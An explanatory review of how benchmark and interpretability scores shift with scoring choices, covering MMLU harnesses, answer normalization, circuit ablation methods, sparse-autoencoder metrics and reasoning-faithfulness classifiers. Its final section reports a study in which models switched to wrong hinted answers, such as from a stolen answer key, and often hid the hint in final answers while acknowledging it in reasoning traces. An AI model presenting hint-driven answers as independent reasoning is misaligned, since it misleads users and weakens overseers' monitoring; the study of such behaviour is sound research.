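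All these BLEU variants are defensible. ROUGE, a related metric that compares a summary with a human-written one, has also been computed with faulty software. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, reviewed more than two thousand papers that used ROUGE and found that most omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores. Grusky also concluded that thousands of papers had used unofficial ROUGE packages that compute scores incorrectly. Since papers seldom named their package, readers usually can't tell which scores are wrong. Papers that used the same faulty package can also share the same error, so readers can mistake their agreement for confirmation.

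SacreBLEU has since become the norm, at least by reputation. *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls it the gold standard for published scores and offers its own faster program for scoring sentences during training.

### Three programs for one exam

Multiple-choice accuracy can also depend on the program that computes it, even though every question has one right answer. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of language models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower there on the MMLU exam than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to the code. The leaderboard used the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program from the nonprofit EleutherAI that runs many benchmarks, while Meta had adapted the code that MMLU's creators published. Hugging Face added a third program, Stanford's HELM, and ran all three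 on eight models.

MMLU has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Each program shows the model five solved examples, then the question with its options labeled A to D. The model responds by giving every token it knows a probability of coming next, and the programs use these probabilities differently:

1. The original code looks only at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as the model's answer. In Hugging Face's illustration, a model gets the point even though it would rather have written "Zygote" than any of the four letters.
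2. HELM has the model write its most probable token. "Zygote" would score nothing.
3. The harness, as it stood in January 2023, compared whole answers, meaning the letter followed by the full text of the option. It combined the probabilities of all the tokens in each answer and took the answer with the highest total.

These are the scores, in percent:

| Model | Original code (compares letters) | HELM (generates a letter) | Harness, January 2023 (compares whole answers) |
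|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B scores 15 points lower under the harness, and Falcon-40B moves from third place to first. Of the 28 pairs of models, 5 change order between the original code and the harness, and all 5 involve a Falcon model. The original code and HELM agree to within 2.4 points on every model and order only two pairs differently, both among models that score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

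The comparison doesn't completely isolate the answer rule, because the prompts also differed slightly. For example, the harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". A bug may also have affected the scores. In a discussion on Hugging Face's site, users described a tokenization fault in the harness that put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. The scores are consistent with this. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B are less than 3 points apart under the original code, but under the harness LLaMA-30B scores 12.7 points lower and Falcon-40B only 3.1 points lower. If the answer rule were the only cause, two models of similar ability would probably lose similar amounts.

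Running several programs on the same models gives good evidence that code can change their ranking, but it doesn't show which program is right. Hugging Face considered choosing whichever program gave the highest average score, reasoning that it would bring out the most ability. That would favor the original code, which also helps weak models by considering only the four answer letters. Volunteers changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rescoring its leaderboard. This made the leaderboard comparable with Meta's paper, but left open whether a model knows the answer if its most likely output is a word like "Zygote" instead of one of the four letters.

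### Long answers and short ones

Comparing whole answers raises a further problem, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 10%, and a rival answer has four tokens with a probability of 50% each. The long answer's total is $0.5^4$, or about 6%, so the short answer wins, although the model found each step of the long one much more likely. Programs correct for this by normalizing the logarithm of the probability. For an answer $a$ to a question $q$, three common scores are

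$$\ln P(a \mid q) \qquad\quad \frac{\ln P(a \mid q)}{\text{length of } a} \qquad\quad \ln \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid \text{no question})}$$

The raw score on the left favors short answers. The middle score divides the raw score by the answer's length in tokens or characters. The score on the right measures how much the question raised the answer's probability, which helps answers with unusual wording. EleutherAI's harness typically reports two accuracies, "acc" from the raw score and "acc_norm" from the score divided by length, so a paper that cites the harness without saying which one it used is ambiguous.

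*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared these formulas on 15 models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, average accuracy was 57.5% with the raw score and 74.5% with the score per character. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the three formulas gave 33.0%, 42.5% and 54.1%.

Their detailed results also contain a reversal that would have misled a developer comparing OLMo-7B with its newer version, OLMo-7B-0424. On CommonsenseQA, the newer version is 2.6 points ahead with the raw score (71.6% against 69.0%) but 6.5 points behind with the score per character (63.5% against 70.0%). With 1,221 questions, the 2.6-point lead could be partly noise, but the 6.5-point gap is harder to dismiss. The newer version ranks fifth of the 15 models by the raw score and eleventh by the score per character. It ranks first, with 85.8%, when the prompt lists the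 options and the model answers with a letter.

Normalization can also add a bias. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and "yes" has one more letter than "no". Dividing by length therefore favors "yes", even though length has no bearing on which answer is correct. This raised the smallest model's accuracy from 56.6% to 61.1%.

### Letters or full answers

The largest differences come from whether the model sees the options. In the cloze format, it sees only the question, and the program compares the probability of each option as a continuation. In the letter format, it sees all the options and picks a letter. By 2024, developers were reporting results from both formats under one name. Meta reported 78.6% for Llama 3 8B on "25-shot" ARC Challenge (with 25 solved examples in the prompt). The Open LLM Leaderboard reported 60.2% for the same model under the same label because it used the cloze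 format. Llama 3 8B beat the older and larger Llama 2 13B by less than a point in the leaderboard's figures and by 11 points in Meta's.

Neither format suits every model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tested five models on ARC Challenge in both the cloze and letter formats. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with cloze and 72.4% with letters, while Falcon-7B scored 40.2% and 25.9%. Weak models often can't follow the letter format, even when they know something about the subject. On an easier set of ARC questions, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% with cloze and 26.5% with letters. EleutherAI had trained that model on its own dataset, and Biderman and colleagues, who include EleutherAI staff, remark that if the letter format had been standard then, they might well have concluded that the dataset was garbage.

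The format can also produce an apparent jump in ability. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU questions throughout its training. In the letter format, its accuracy stayed at the guessing rate until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, then climbed. In the cloze format, its accuracy was above the guessing rate early on. A researcher who tested only the letter format would have seen what looked like an emergent ability, although part of the gain came from the model learning to answer in that format.

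### Two standards that disagree

OLMES, the standard that Gu and colleagues proposed, fixes these choices for ten multiple-choice tests. It specifies the exact prompts, five hand-picked examples for each test, the questions to use and the normalization. It runs each test in both formats and keeps the better score. In the scores they checked, small changes to the wording or the examples made a difference of at most a few points, and the average over four variants stayed within 1.4 points of the standard score.

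Most of these choices have reasons. Gu and colleagues usually picked the normalization that gave the highest scores. For BoolQ, however, they rejected division by length even though it scored slightly higher on average, because the advantage came from the spelling of "yes". Reporting each model's score from its better format is sensible when a weak model is only guessing letters, but it means that two scores in the same column may come from different formats. On ARC Challenge, Llama 2 7B's 54.2% comes from the cloze format and Llama 2 13B's 67.3% from letters. With letters for both, the gap would be 14.7 points instead of 13.1.

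Written standards can still conflict. For MMLU, OLMES prescribes the macro average over the 57 subjects, on the grounds that it better represents the range of fields. Biderman and colleagues call the pooled average over questions the correct one, because the official MMLU script uses it. They say the two averages differ by several percentage points. In the results that Gu and colleagues published for 15 models, the difference is at most 1.6 points, and only models within 0.2 points of each other change places. For those models at least, the choice of average matters much less than the choice of format.

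Under the harness's own rules, the "correct" version of a test is mostly the customary one. When versions conflict, EleutherAI follows any widespread agreement among people who train large models, and turns to an official implementation only if there is no such agreement. Biderman and colleagues give practical reasons for this. Developers are hard to persuade, and many don't let others run their models, so outsiders have to copy the developers' methods to get comparable numbers. This makes comparison easier, but it also gives the companies being evaluated a lot of influence over how they are evaluated.

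Naming a program and its version may not be enough to reproduce a score, either. ykoreeda (2023), in *MMLU reproducibility issue*, reported that averaging the harness's subject scores did not reproduce the leaderboard's MMLU figure. Hugging Face replied that it applied its own processing to the harness's output. A fixed standard also lets developers tune models to it, and Biderman and colleagues observed them doing this with the separator tokens that particular versions of the harness used.

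### The move to generated answers

The models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and evaluation has changed since. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests with harder ones. Stanford's HELM now has a maintenance-mode policy, according to its documentation. The gaps of 15 or 20 points described here are therefore not estimates for current models.

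Length normalization, one cause of those gaps, doesn't arise when a model writes its answer. Outside users often have to test models this way because many companies don't reveal the token probabilities needed to compare whole answers. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes an early version of this approach. The researchers had each model write a letter, gave every model the same five examples per subject, and used the same prompts for all models except Claude. They published the raw prompts and predictions and compared their scores with the developers' reported scores. Gu and colleagues note that the comparison revealed noticeable discrepancies, which they attribute to differences in prompt formatting.

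Scoring generated answers also requires a program to find the answer in the model's text, often by searching for a set pattern of words. A model that correctly writes "the answer is probably B" may score nothing if the program accepts only a bare letter. Biderman and colleagues warn that such patterns can favor models whose style is close to what the test's designers expected. Unless researchers release the extraction code or the model's outputs, readers can't tell a wrong answer from a right one in an unexpected format.

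## Interpretability scores recomputed under different definitions

Interpretability researchers score explanations of how a model computes its answers, whereas benchmarks score the answers themselves. An explanation might be a claim that a certain part of a network does a certain job. Nobody knows the true explanation for most networks, so researchers test a proposed one by altering the network and measuring what happens, and the score depends on how they alter it.

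Several groups have rescored published explanations, changing one choice in the test at a time. Some changes only require recalculating the score. Others require new runs, but the network and the explanation stay the same, so any difference in score must come from the test.

### One circuit, many scores

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe is largely responsible for the network's performance on a task. The most studied circuit is the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model tends to continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that this behavior is largely due to a small set of attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. They tested this by ablation, which means overwriting a component's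 activity so that it no longer carries the relevant information. The circuit passes the test if the model still favors "Mary" after they ablate everything outside the circuit.

Their score compares logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

$$\text{logit difference recovered} = 100\% \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{circuit}}}{\Delta_{\text{full}}}$$

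Here $\Delta$ is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the incorrect one. The full model gives $\Delta_{\text{full}}$, and the model with everything outside the circuit ablated gives $\Delta_{\text{circuit}}$. At 100%, the circuit favors "Mary" over "John" as strongly as the full model does. Above 100% it favors "Mary" more strongly, and below zero it favors "John". Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%.

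Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in different ways. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections, or edges, but had ablated whole components, or nodes. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one component receives. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores.

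The scores also depended on which values replaced each component's activity. Wang and colleagues used the component's mean activity over prompts that mention three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Resampling instead uses its activity on one such prompt. This gave lower scores, though the drop was statistically significant only for nodes.

The circuit also specifies the sentence positions where each component matters. When Miller and colleagues ablated at every position instead of following this specification, the scores were consistently lower.

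Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging required no new runs and gave substantially higher percentages. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model barely favors either name on them. Scores on ordinary prompts also varied a lot, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

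Even minor details changed the score. It was higher for sentences that introduce the two people in one order than in the other, and it rose steadily with the number of three-name prompts used to compute the means.

Ablating edges at the specified positions is the version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, and its median score is well over 100%. Under this test, the circuit appears to show the behavior more strongly than the full model does, whereas under the original test it appeared slightly weaker. Miller and colleagues suggest that such a score would have given the original researchers much less confidence and might have led them to include different edges. That can't be verified, but researchers do use these scores to decide what belongs in a circuit.

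Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive. One, in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, did much better under edge ablation with means than with resampled values. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. If researchers replace the whole model's activity with means, its accuracy is about 33%, the same as guessing. If they resample, it is 0%, because the replacement prompt always concerns a player of a different sport. The two methods therefore give the scale different floors. (The low scores don't refute the sports study, whose authors wanted to find where the model recalls facts and did not claim to have found the full circuit.)

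Miller and colleagues compared seven studies from 2020 to 2023 and found that no two used the same method. In the table, "remove" means running the model on a normal prompt and overwriting everything outside the circuit. "Restore" means running it on an altered prompt and copying in the circuit's activity from a normal one. MLPs are the blocks that process each position separately, and a path is a chain of edges.

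| Subject of the study | Parts considered | Unit replaced | Replacement value | Positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | From a normal prompt | All | Restore |
| Stored facts | Layers | Node | From a normal prompt | Specified | Restore |
| Indirect objects | Heads | Node | Mean | Specified | Remove |
| Automated circuit discovery | Heads, MLPs | Edge | From an altered prompt | All | Remove |
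| Python documentation | Heads | Node | From a normal prompt | All | Restore |
| Comparing numbers | Heads, MLPs | Path | From an altered prompt | All | Remove |
| Athletes' sports | Heads, MLPs | Path | From an altered prompt | Specified | Remove |

The "remove" and "restore" tests are not interchangeable, because removing confines the normal signal to the circuit, while restoring also lets it pass through edges outside the circuit. Two of the studies, one on indirect objects and one on Python documentation, also used one method to find the circuit and another to test it.

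### When the true circuit depends on the test

If every network had one true circuit for each task, these disagreements would only be measurement error. Miller and colleagues checked this on tiny networks made with Tracr, which compiles a written program into a network's weights. Researchers can therefore read off what each edge does.

One of these networks reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". An attention head uses one edge from the input only to get each letter's position in the string. Positions are the same in every string, so replacing the edge's activity with its activity on another string (resampling) preserves this information, and the network still works. Replacing the activity with zeros removes the information. The edge is therefore part of the true circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

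This had affected a published comparison. Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic methods of finding circuits on two compiled networks. All three methods used or approximated resampling, but the answer key listed the edges needed under zero ablation, and none of the methods recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues graded against the edges needed under resampling, all three methods got a perfect score. (They had also adapted two of the methods to work on edges.)

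They conclude that researchers should test a circuit of edges with edge ablation, and a circuit with specified positions at those positions. Otherwise, there is often no clearly correct method, and the choice depends on the research question. Zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name at all, while mean ablation suits those who take that for granted and want to know how the model predicts the right name.

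This argument is persuasive for replacement values, where each option corresponds to a different task for the circuit, but it doesn't extend to every choice they varied. Changing the number of prompts behind a mean doesn't change the task, and using more prompts gives a better estimate. An average of ratios is also hard to defend, whatever the question, when a few prompts can push it into the thousands of percent.

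Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a library that supports mean, zero and resample ablation and ran much faster in their test than the most popular existing code. Researchers can use a tool like this to quickly report a circuit's score under several definitions.

### What circuit benchmarks adopted

A year later, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, still described circuit metrics as largely unstandardized. Their benchmark fixes several of the choices. Each test prompt comes with set altered prompts, and every evaluation takes its replacement values from these. The score also subtracts a floor:

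$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full network, and $\varnothing$ the network with everything ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full network, 3 for the circuit, and −2 for the fully ablated network, which means the ablated network favors the other answer. Wang and colleagues' formula gives 75%, while the formula with a floor gives 5/6, or about 83%.

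Mueller and colleagues also noticed that researchers used circuit faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted the parts that help a network do a task, and others wanted every part that matters, including parts that make it do worse. The benchmark therefore has two scores, both computed over circuits of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of the network's edges in the circuit:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

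A higher CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is better, as is a lower CMD (integrated circuit-model distance). The two metrics can rank methods differently when a circuit scores above 100%. A method whose circuits always score 120% has a CPR of 1.20 and a CMD of 0.20, while one whose circuits always score 95% has a CPR of 0.95 and a CMD of 0.05. The first method therefore ranks higher on CPR but lower on CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later circuit-finding competition that used both metrics.

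Using the same ablation in every test made methods comparable, but it also favored those that search with that ablation. One method, which quickly approximates each edge's importance, had a CMD of 0.03 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 when it searched with altered prompts and 0.29 when it searched with means. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since searching with altered prompts resembles the test more closely. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit. In that model, the method matched the true edges better with means (0.78, where 1 is perfect) than with altered prompts (0.73). The gap is small and comes from a single model, but it shows that the search with the best CMD may not be the best at finding the right edges.

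Another problem is how the metrics weight different circuit sizes. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Slaying the Hydra* that CPR and CMD give small circuits too little weight, although finding small circuits is the goal. The benchmark's settings support this criticism. It approximates the area from ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. The circuit with half the edges gets 40% of the weight, while the six circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer get about 7% combined.

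Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a score that measures area on a logarithmic scale of circuit size. They compare two sets of circuits for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first set works well even at small sizes, while the second works only at larger sizes and then overshoots. The second set does better on both CPR and CMD, but the first does better on the new score. Some caution is warranted because their own method of finding circuits does well on the new score, though it also beat a rival method's published circuits on CMD.

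Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found a reversal in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, which has backup heads that take over when the main heads stop working. Ablating the main heads alone reduced the logit difference by only 0.14, because the backups compensated, while ablating the backups reduced it by 0.74, so the backups looked more important. The researchers then averaged over tests that hold various later components at their normal values, so that those components can't compensate. The main heads now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The main heads contribute more to what the network normally does, but removing them reduces its performance less.

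Outside the benchmark, "faithfulness" still has several meanings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the ratio with a floor but applies mean ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines faithfulness as the divergence between the output probabilities of the circuit and the model, so zero is a perfect score and higher is worse. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the floor comes from ablating every attention head and MLP neuron. The test of the circuit, however, leaves the heads and the earlier layers intact, so even a circuit with no neurons could score above zero.

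Some researchers now check whether their results hold under a different ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) takes its replacement values from altered prompts but also tests means. With means, the Python-documentation circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. The choice of ablation can therefore determine whether a circuit appears to work.

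### Three ways to measure unexplained variance

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a different kind of explanation. At each layer, a network represents its input as a long list of numbers called an activation. An SAE approximates each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. Researchers hope each feature stands for something a person can recognize, and they usually check first how closely the sum matches the original activation.

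A common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of the variation that the reconstruction misses. Researchers have used at least three formulas for it. Write $x_n$ for the $n$th of $N$ activations, $\hat{x}_n$ for its reconstruction and $\mu$ for the mean activation:

$$\text{pooled FVU} = \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \mu\rVert^2} \qquad\qquad \text{per-activation FVU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n\rVert^2}{\lVert x_n - \mu\rVert^2}$$

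$$\text{per-dimension FVU} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\sum_n (x_{nj} - \hat{x}_{nj})^2}{\sum_n (x_{nj} - \mu_j)^2}$$

Pooled FVU, the usual statistical definition, divides the average squared error by the average squared distance from the mean. Per-activation FVU computes this ratio for each activation and then averages the ratios, so errors count for more on activations close to the mean. Per-dimension FVU computes the ratio separately for each of the $d$ dimensions and averages the results, so a dimension that hardly varies counts as much as one that varies a lot.

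*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) divides the squared error by the error from always predicting the mean, which amounts to pooled FVU. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) also pools before dividing, but uses the variance of the errors instead of their squared size. An SAE whose reconstructions were all off by the same amount in the same direction would score 100% variance explained under the second formula but less under pooled FVU.

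### How clustering seemed to beat SAEs

Mixing these formulas once changed an experiment's conclusion. An interpretability researcher wanted to know whether SAEs reconstruct activations well because networks build activations out of features, or because activations fall into clumps that any method could exploit. The researcher tested this with k-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with the center of its group, like an SAE that can use only one feature at a time.

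On Pythia-70M, a small model, clustering appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with more than 100 active features seemed to match it. But the researcher had scored the clusters with pooled fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and taken the SAEs' scores from a website that used per-activation FVU. With pooled FVU for both, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, comparable to basic SAEs but less than better ones, which often explain more than 90%. The researcher had also forgotten to subtract the mean when calculating the variance, but fixing that barely changed the results.

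After the correction, clustering no longer appeared to beat SAEs, and the researcher now considers the result evidence neither for nor against them. When another researcher tried the comparison on GPT-2, clustering explained about 87% and an SAE with 32 active features about 95%. Both experiments were informal, and the Pythia SAEs may have been weak, so the results don't establish how far SAEs in general outperform clustering.

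The per-activation formula came from two widely used programs, the SAE library SAELens and the test suite SAEBench. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used the suite to compare more than 200 SAEs. One reader of the clustering results thought the formula had to be a bug, because its result isn't a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be close to zero. The researcher who had pointed out the discrepancy also preferred pooled FVU, but thought people regarded the two formulas as alternative definitions.

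The SAEBench paper can't settle the dispute, because it gives a formula for loss recovered but not for explained variance. The objection to the name is stronger than the claim that there is a bug, because an average of relative errors can be a sensible measure but is not a share of the variance.

The researcher also discussed changing SAEBench's code with its developers, either to replace the per-activation formula or to report the results of both formulas. Anyone who quotes explained variance from these programs should therefore state the version and the formula.

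In practice the choice may matter little, as long as everyone makes the same one. Across a set of SAEs, the two figures were nearly proportional, though the ratio between them differed from layer to layer. Some algebra suggests why. Let $D$ be an activation's squared distance from the mean. If the size of an SAE's errors is unrelated to $D$, then

$$\text{per-activation FVU} = \text{pooled FVU} \times \text{mean}(D) \times \text{mean}(1/D)$$

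The product of the two means depends only on the activations, so it is the same for every SAE on a layer but can differ between layers. It is at least 1, so per-activation FVU makes such an SAE look worse. The error in the clustering experiment is in the same direction.

The ranking can still change if some SAEs reconstruct activations better near the mean and others do better far from it. Suppose half the activations have a squared distance of 10 from the mean and half have a squared distance of 1. Suppose also that one SAE has squared errors of 1 on the distant half and 0.4 on the near half, while another has errors of 2 on the distant half and 0.1 on the near half. Pooled FVU is 13% for the first SAE and 19% for the second, but per-activation FVU is 25% for the first and 15% for the second. The near-proportional results suggest that such reversals were uncommon among the SAEs in that comparison.

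### Loss recovered depends on the baseline

Even a close reconstruction may miss something that the network needs. Researchers therefore also put the SAE's reconstruction into the running model in place of the original activation and measure the model's loss, which is higher when it predicts text badly. To turn this into a percentage, they need a baseline loss for a useless reconstruction:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{baseline loss} - \text{loss with SAE}}{\text{baseline loss} - \text{original loss}}$$

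Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, get the baseline by replacing the activation with zeros, as do Karvonen and colleagues. How bad the baseline is makes a large difference. In this invented example, the original model has a loss of 3.0:

| | Loss with SAE | Loss recovered, baseline 13.0 | Loss recovered, baseline 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
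| First SAE | 3.2 | 98% | 90% |
| Second SAE | 3.4 | 96% | 80% |

The second SAE does twice as much damage as the first, but with the harsher baseline they look almost equally good.

Gao and colleagues criticize the zero baseline because it gives even very poor reconstructions a high score. Their SAEs work on the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, and replacing it with zeros causes a very high loss. They prefer to measure how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. When they put their largest SAE, which has 16 million features, into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss when measured against the zero baseline.

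The two figures give very different impressions of the same SAE. Large increases in compute produce small improvements in loss, so a small rise in loss is equivalent to a large reduction in compute. The compute figure is more informative about how much performance is missing, but it doesn't mean the SAE captured a tenth of GPT-4's features. It is also harder to calculate, because researchers need to know how loss falls with compute for comparable models. OpenAI had a series of models that shared GPT-4's design, but most outside researchers have no such series.

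Chaudhry and colleagues keep the percentage but use the mean activation of each batch of text as the baseline. They argue that zeros push the network into states it never normally enters, which exaggerates the baseline loss. The mean is a more demanding baseline because it already captures what most activations have in common. They call their score "CE recovered", after cross-entropy, the usual measure of loss. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same name for a score with a zero baseline, so readers can't compare the two papers' percentages directly.

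Changing the baseline can't reorder SAEs at the same position in the same model if they all use the same baseline, because loss recovered is then a linear function of the loss with the SAE. It can reorder SAEs at different layers, where the baselines may differ. Suppose the model's loss without an SAE is 3.0. If one layer has a baseline of 13.0 and its SAE gives a loss of 3.3, the SAE recovers 97%. If another layer has a baseline of 5.0 and its SAE gives a loss of 3.1, that SAE recovers only 95%, although it raises the loss by a third as much.

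### Good reconstructions and useful features

Even if researchers agreed on a formula for reconstruction, it might not be the right thing to measure. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly, with only one feature active at a time, by giving each activation its own feature. Such an SAE would explain all the variance without revealing anything about how the network works.

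An explanation of a feature can get a high interpretability score even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An earlier automated test gave a high score to the explanation that the feature responds to every "stop", because the test depended mostly on recall. It gave little weight to precision, which would be low here because the explanation also covers uses of "stop" that don't activate the feature.

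The choice between precision and recall can also change which SAEs look better. Gao and colleagues generated explanations for two designs, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, and the older ReLU SAEs. The explanations of TopK features had slightly lower precision than those of ReLU features but more than 1.5 times the recall, which gives TopK the higher F1.

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to measure more than reconstruction. It scores each SAE with eight metrics, using shared code and the same settings. The Matryoshka design was slightly worse than the leading designs at reconstructing activations with few features, but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual numbers of active features. Its advantage on at least one of these metrics appeared in Gemma-2-2B but not in the smaller Pythia-160M.

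One of the eight metrics measures feature absorption, in which a feature for words starting with S, for example, fails to respond to some of those words because other features respond to them instead. Karvonen and colleagues changed the original metric to count partial absorption and to work at every layer, so its scores aren't interchangeable with earlier ones. They also don't combine the eight metrics into a single score, because the weights would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs.

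## The same model answers scored under different rules: reasoning, misalignment and hallucination

Circuit scores usually change because researchers have rerun the network differently. Tests of a model's behavior allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can save the model's answers and score the same text repeatedly. But rescoring can't show which rule is right, which takes an argument about what the number is for or outside evidence such as human labels.

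### Three classifiers for reasoning faithfulness

The 10,276 cases of hinted reasoning in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) came from the twelve models' answers to 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions). The models answered the questions first without hints, then with hints that cited a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, an answer key in the question's metadata, the answer that an automated grader expected, or a stolen answer key. A case counted only if the model switched to the hinted answer.

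Young scored these cases with three classifiers:

| Classifier | How it decides | Share judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | Looks for any of 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Pipeline | Accepts every phrase match and sends the other cases to three language models, which vote | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reads every case and decides whether the answer depended on the hint | 69.7% |

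The pipeline always scores at least as high as the phrase search, because it accepts everything the phrase search accepts and adds more. Sonnet can score lower than the phrase search, because it may reject reasoning that mentions the hint.

The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet varies greatly with the kind of hint. It is 43.4 points for the professor's opinion and 2.9 points for the automated grader. In 883 of the 2,034 professor cases, only the pipeline judged the reasoning faithful, while in 2 cases only Sonnet did. The small gap on the grader hint understates how often the two classifiers disagreed. They differed on 543 of those 2,829 cases (19%), but 313 disagreements went one way and 230 the other, so most canceled out.

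The choice of classifier also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Of the 66 pairs of models, 15 change order, and 11 of those include Qwen3.5-27B or OLMo-3.1-32B.

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. For example, Sonnet rejects reasoning in which the model mentions its supposed earlier answer of C, then reaches C through a calculation that looks independent.

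Sonnet's stricter rule has some merit here. In all 10,276 cases, the model switched from its original answer to a wrong one that the hint suggested, so reasoning that presents the wrong answer as independently calculated is probably misleading, even if it mentions the hint. A mention still helps someone monitoring the model, because it shows that the model detected the hint.

The difference between mention and dependence can't explain every disagreement, though. The pipeline's three language models and Sonnet were all asked whether the answer depended on the hint, but in 722 cases the three models' vote was no and Sonnet's answer was yes. Those disagreements come from the judges rather than the rule, or perhaps from Young's cutting the reasoning to 4,000 characters before giving it to the three models.

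The result also depends on which text is searched. These models write a long reasoning trace and then a shorter answer for the user. When Young searched the two separately for keywords, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93.0% of traces and in no final answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged it slightly more often than DeepSeek-R1 in traces (97.8% against 95.5%) but far less often in final answers (5.3% against 72.5%). A developer who can read the traces and a user who sees only the answers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which DeepSeek model is more open about the hint. Keyword searches are crude, but differences this large are unlikely to be artifacts.

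### Which hinted answers belong in the denominator

Like Young, Chen and colleagues calculated the rate only over cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer. This makes sense because the reasoning need not mention a hint that didn't affect the answer. But a model may also switch for other reasons and reach the hinted answer by chance. If its reasoning then doesn't mention the hint, the case counts as unfaithful even though the hint had no effect.

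Chen and colleagues corrected their score for such chance changes. A rough correction with invented numbers shows the possible effect. Suppose that on four-option questions, a model switches to the hinted option 20 times and to each of the other two options 4 times. About 4 of the 20 switches would then have happened without the hint. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 8 of the switches, and the hint caused all 8, the raw rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Counting only the 16 switches that the hint probably caused, the rate is 50%. Young's rate isn't corrected this way, so it may somewhat understate faithfulness.

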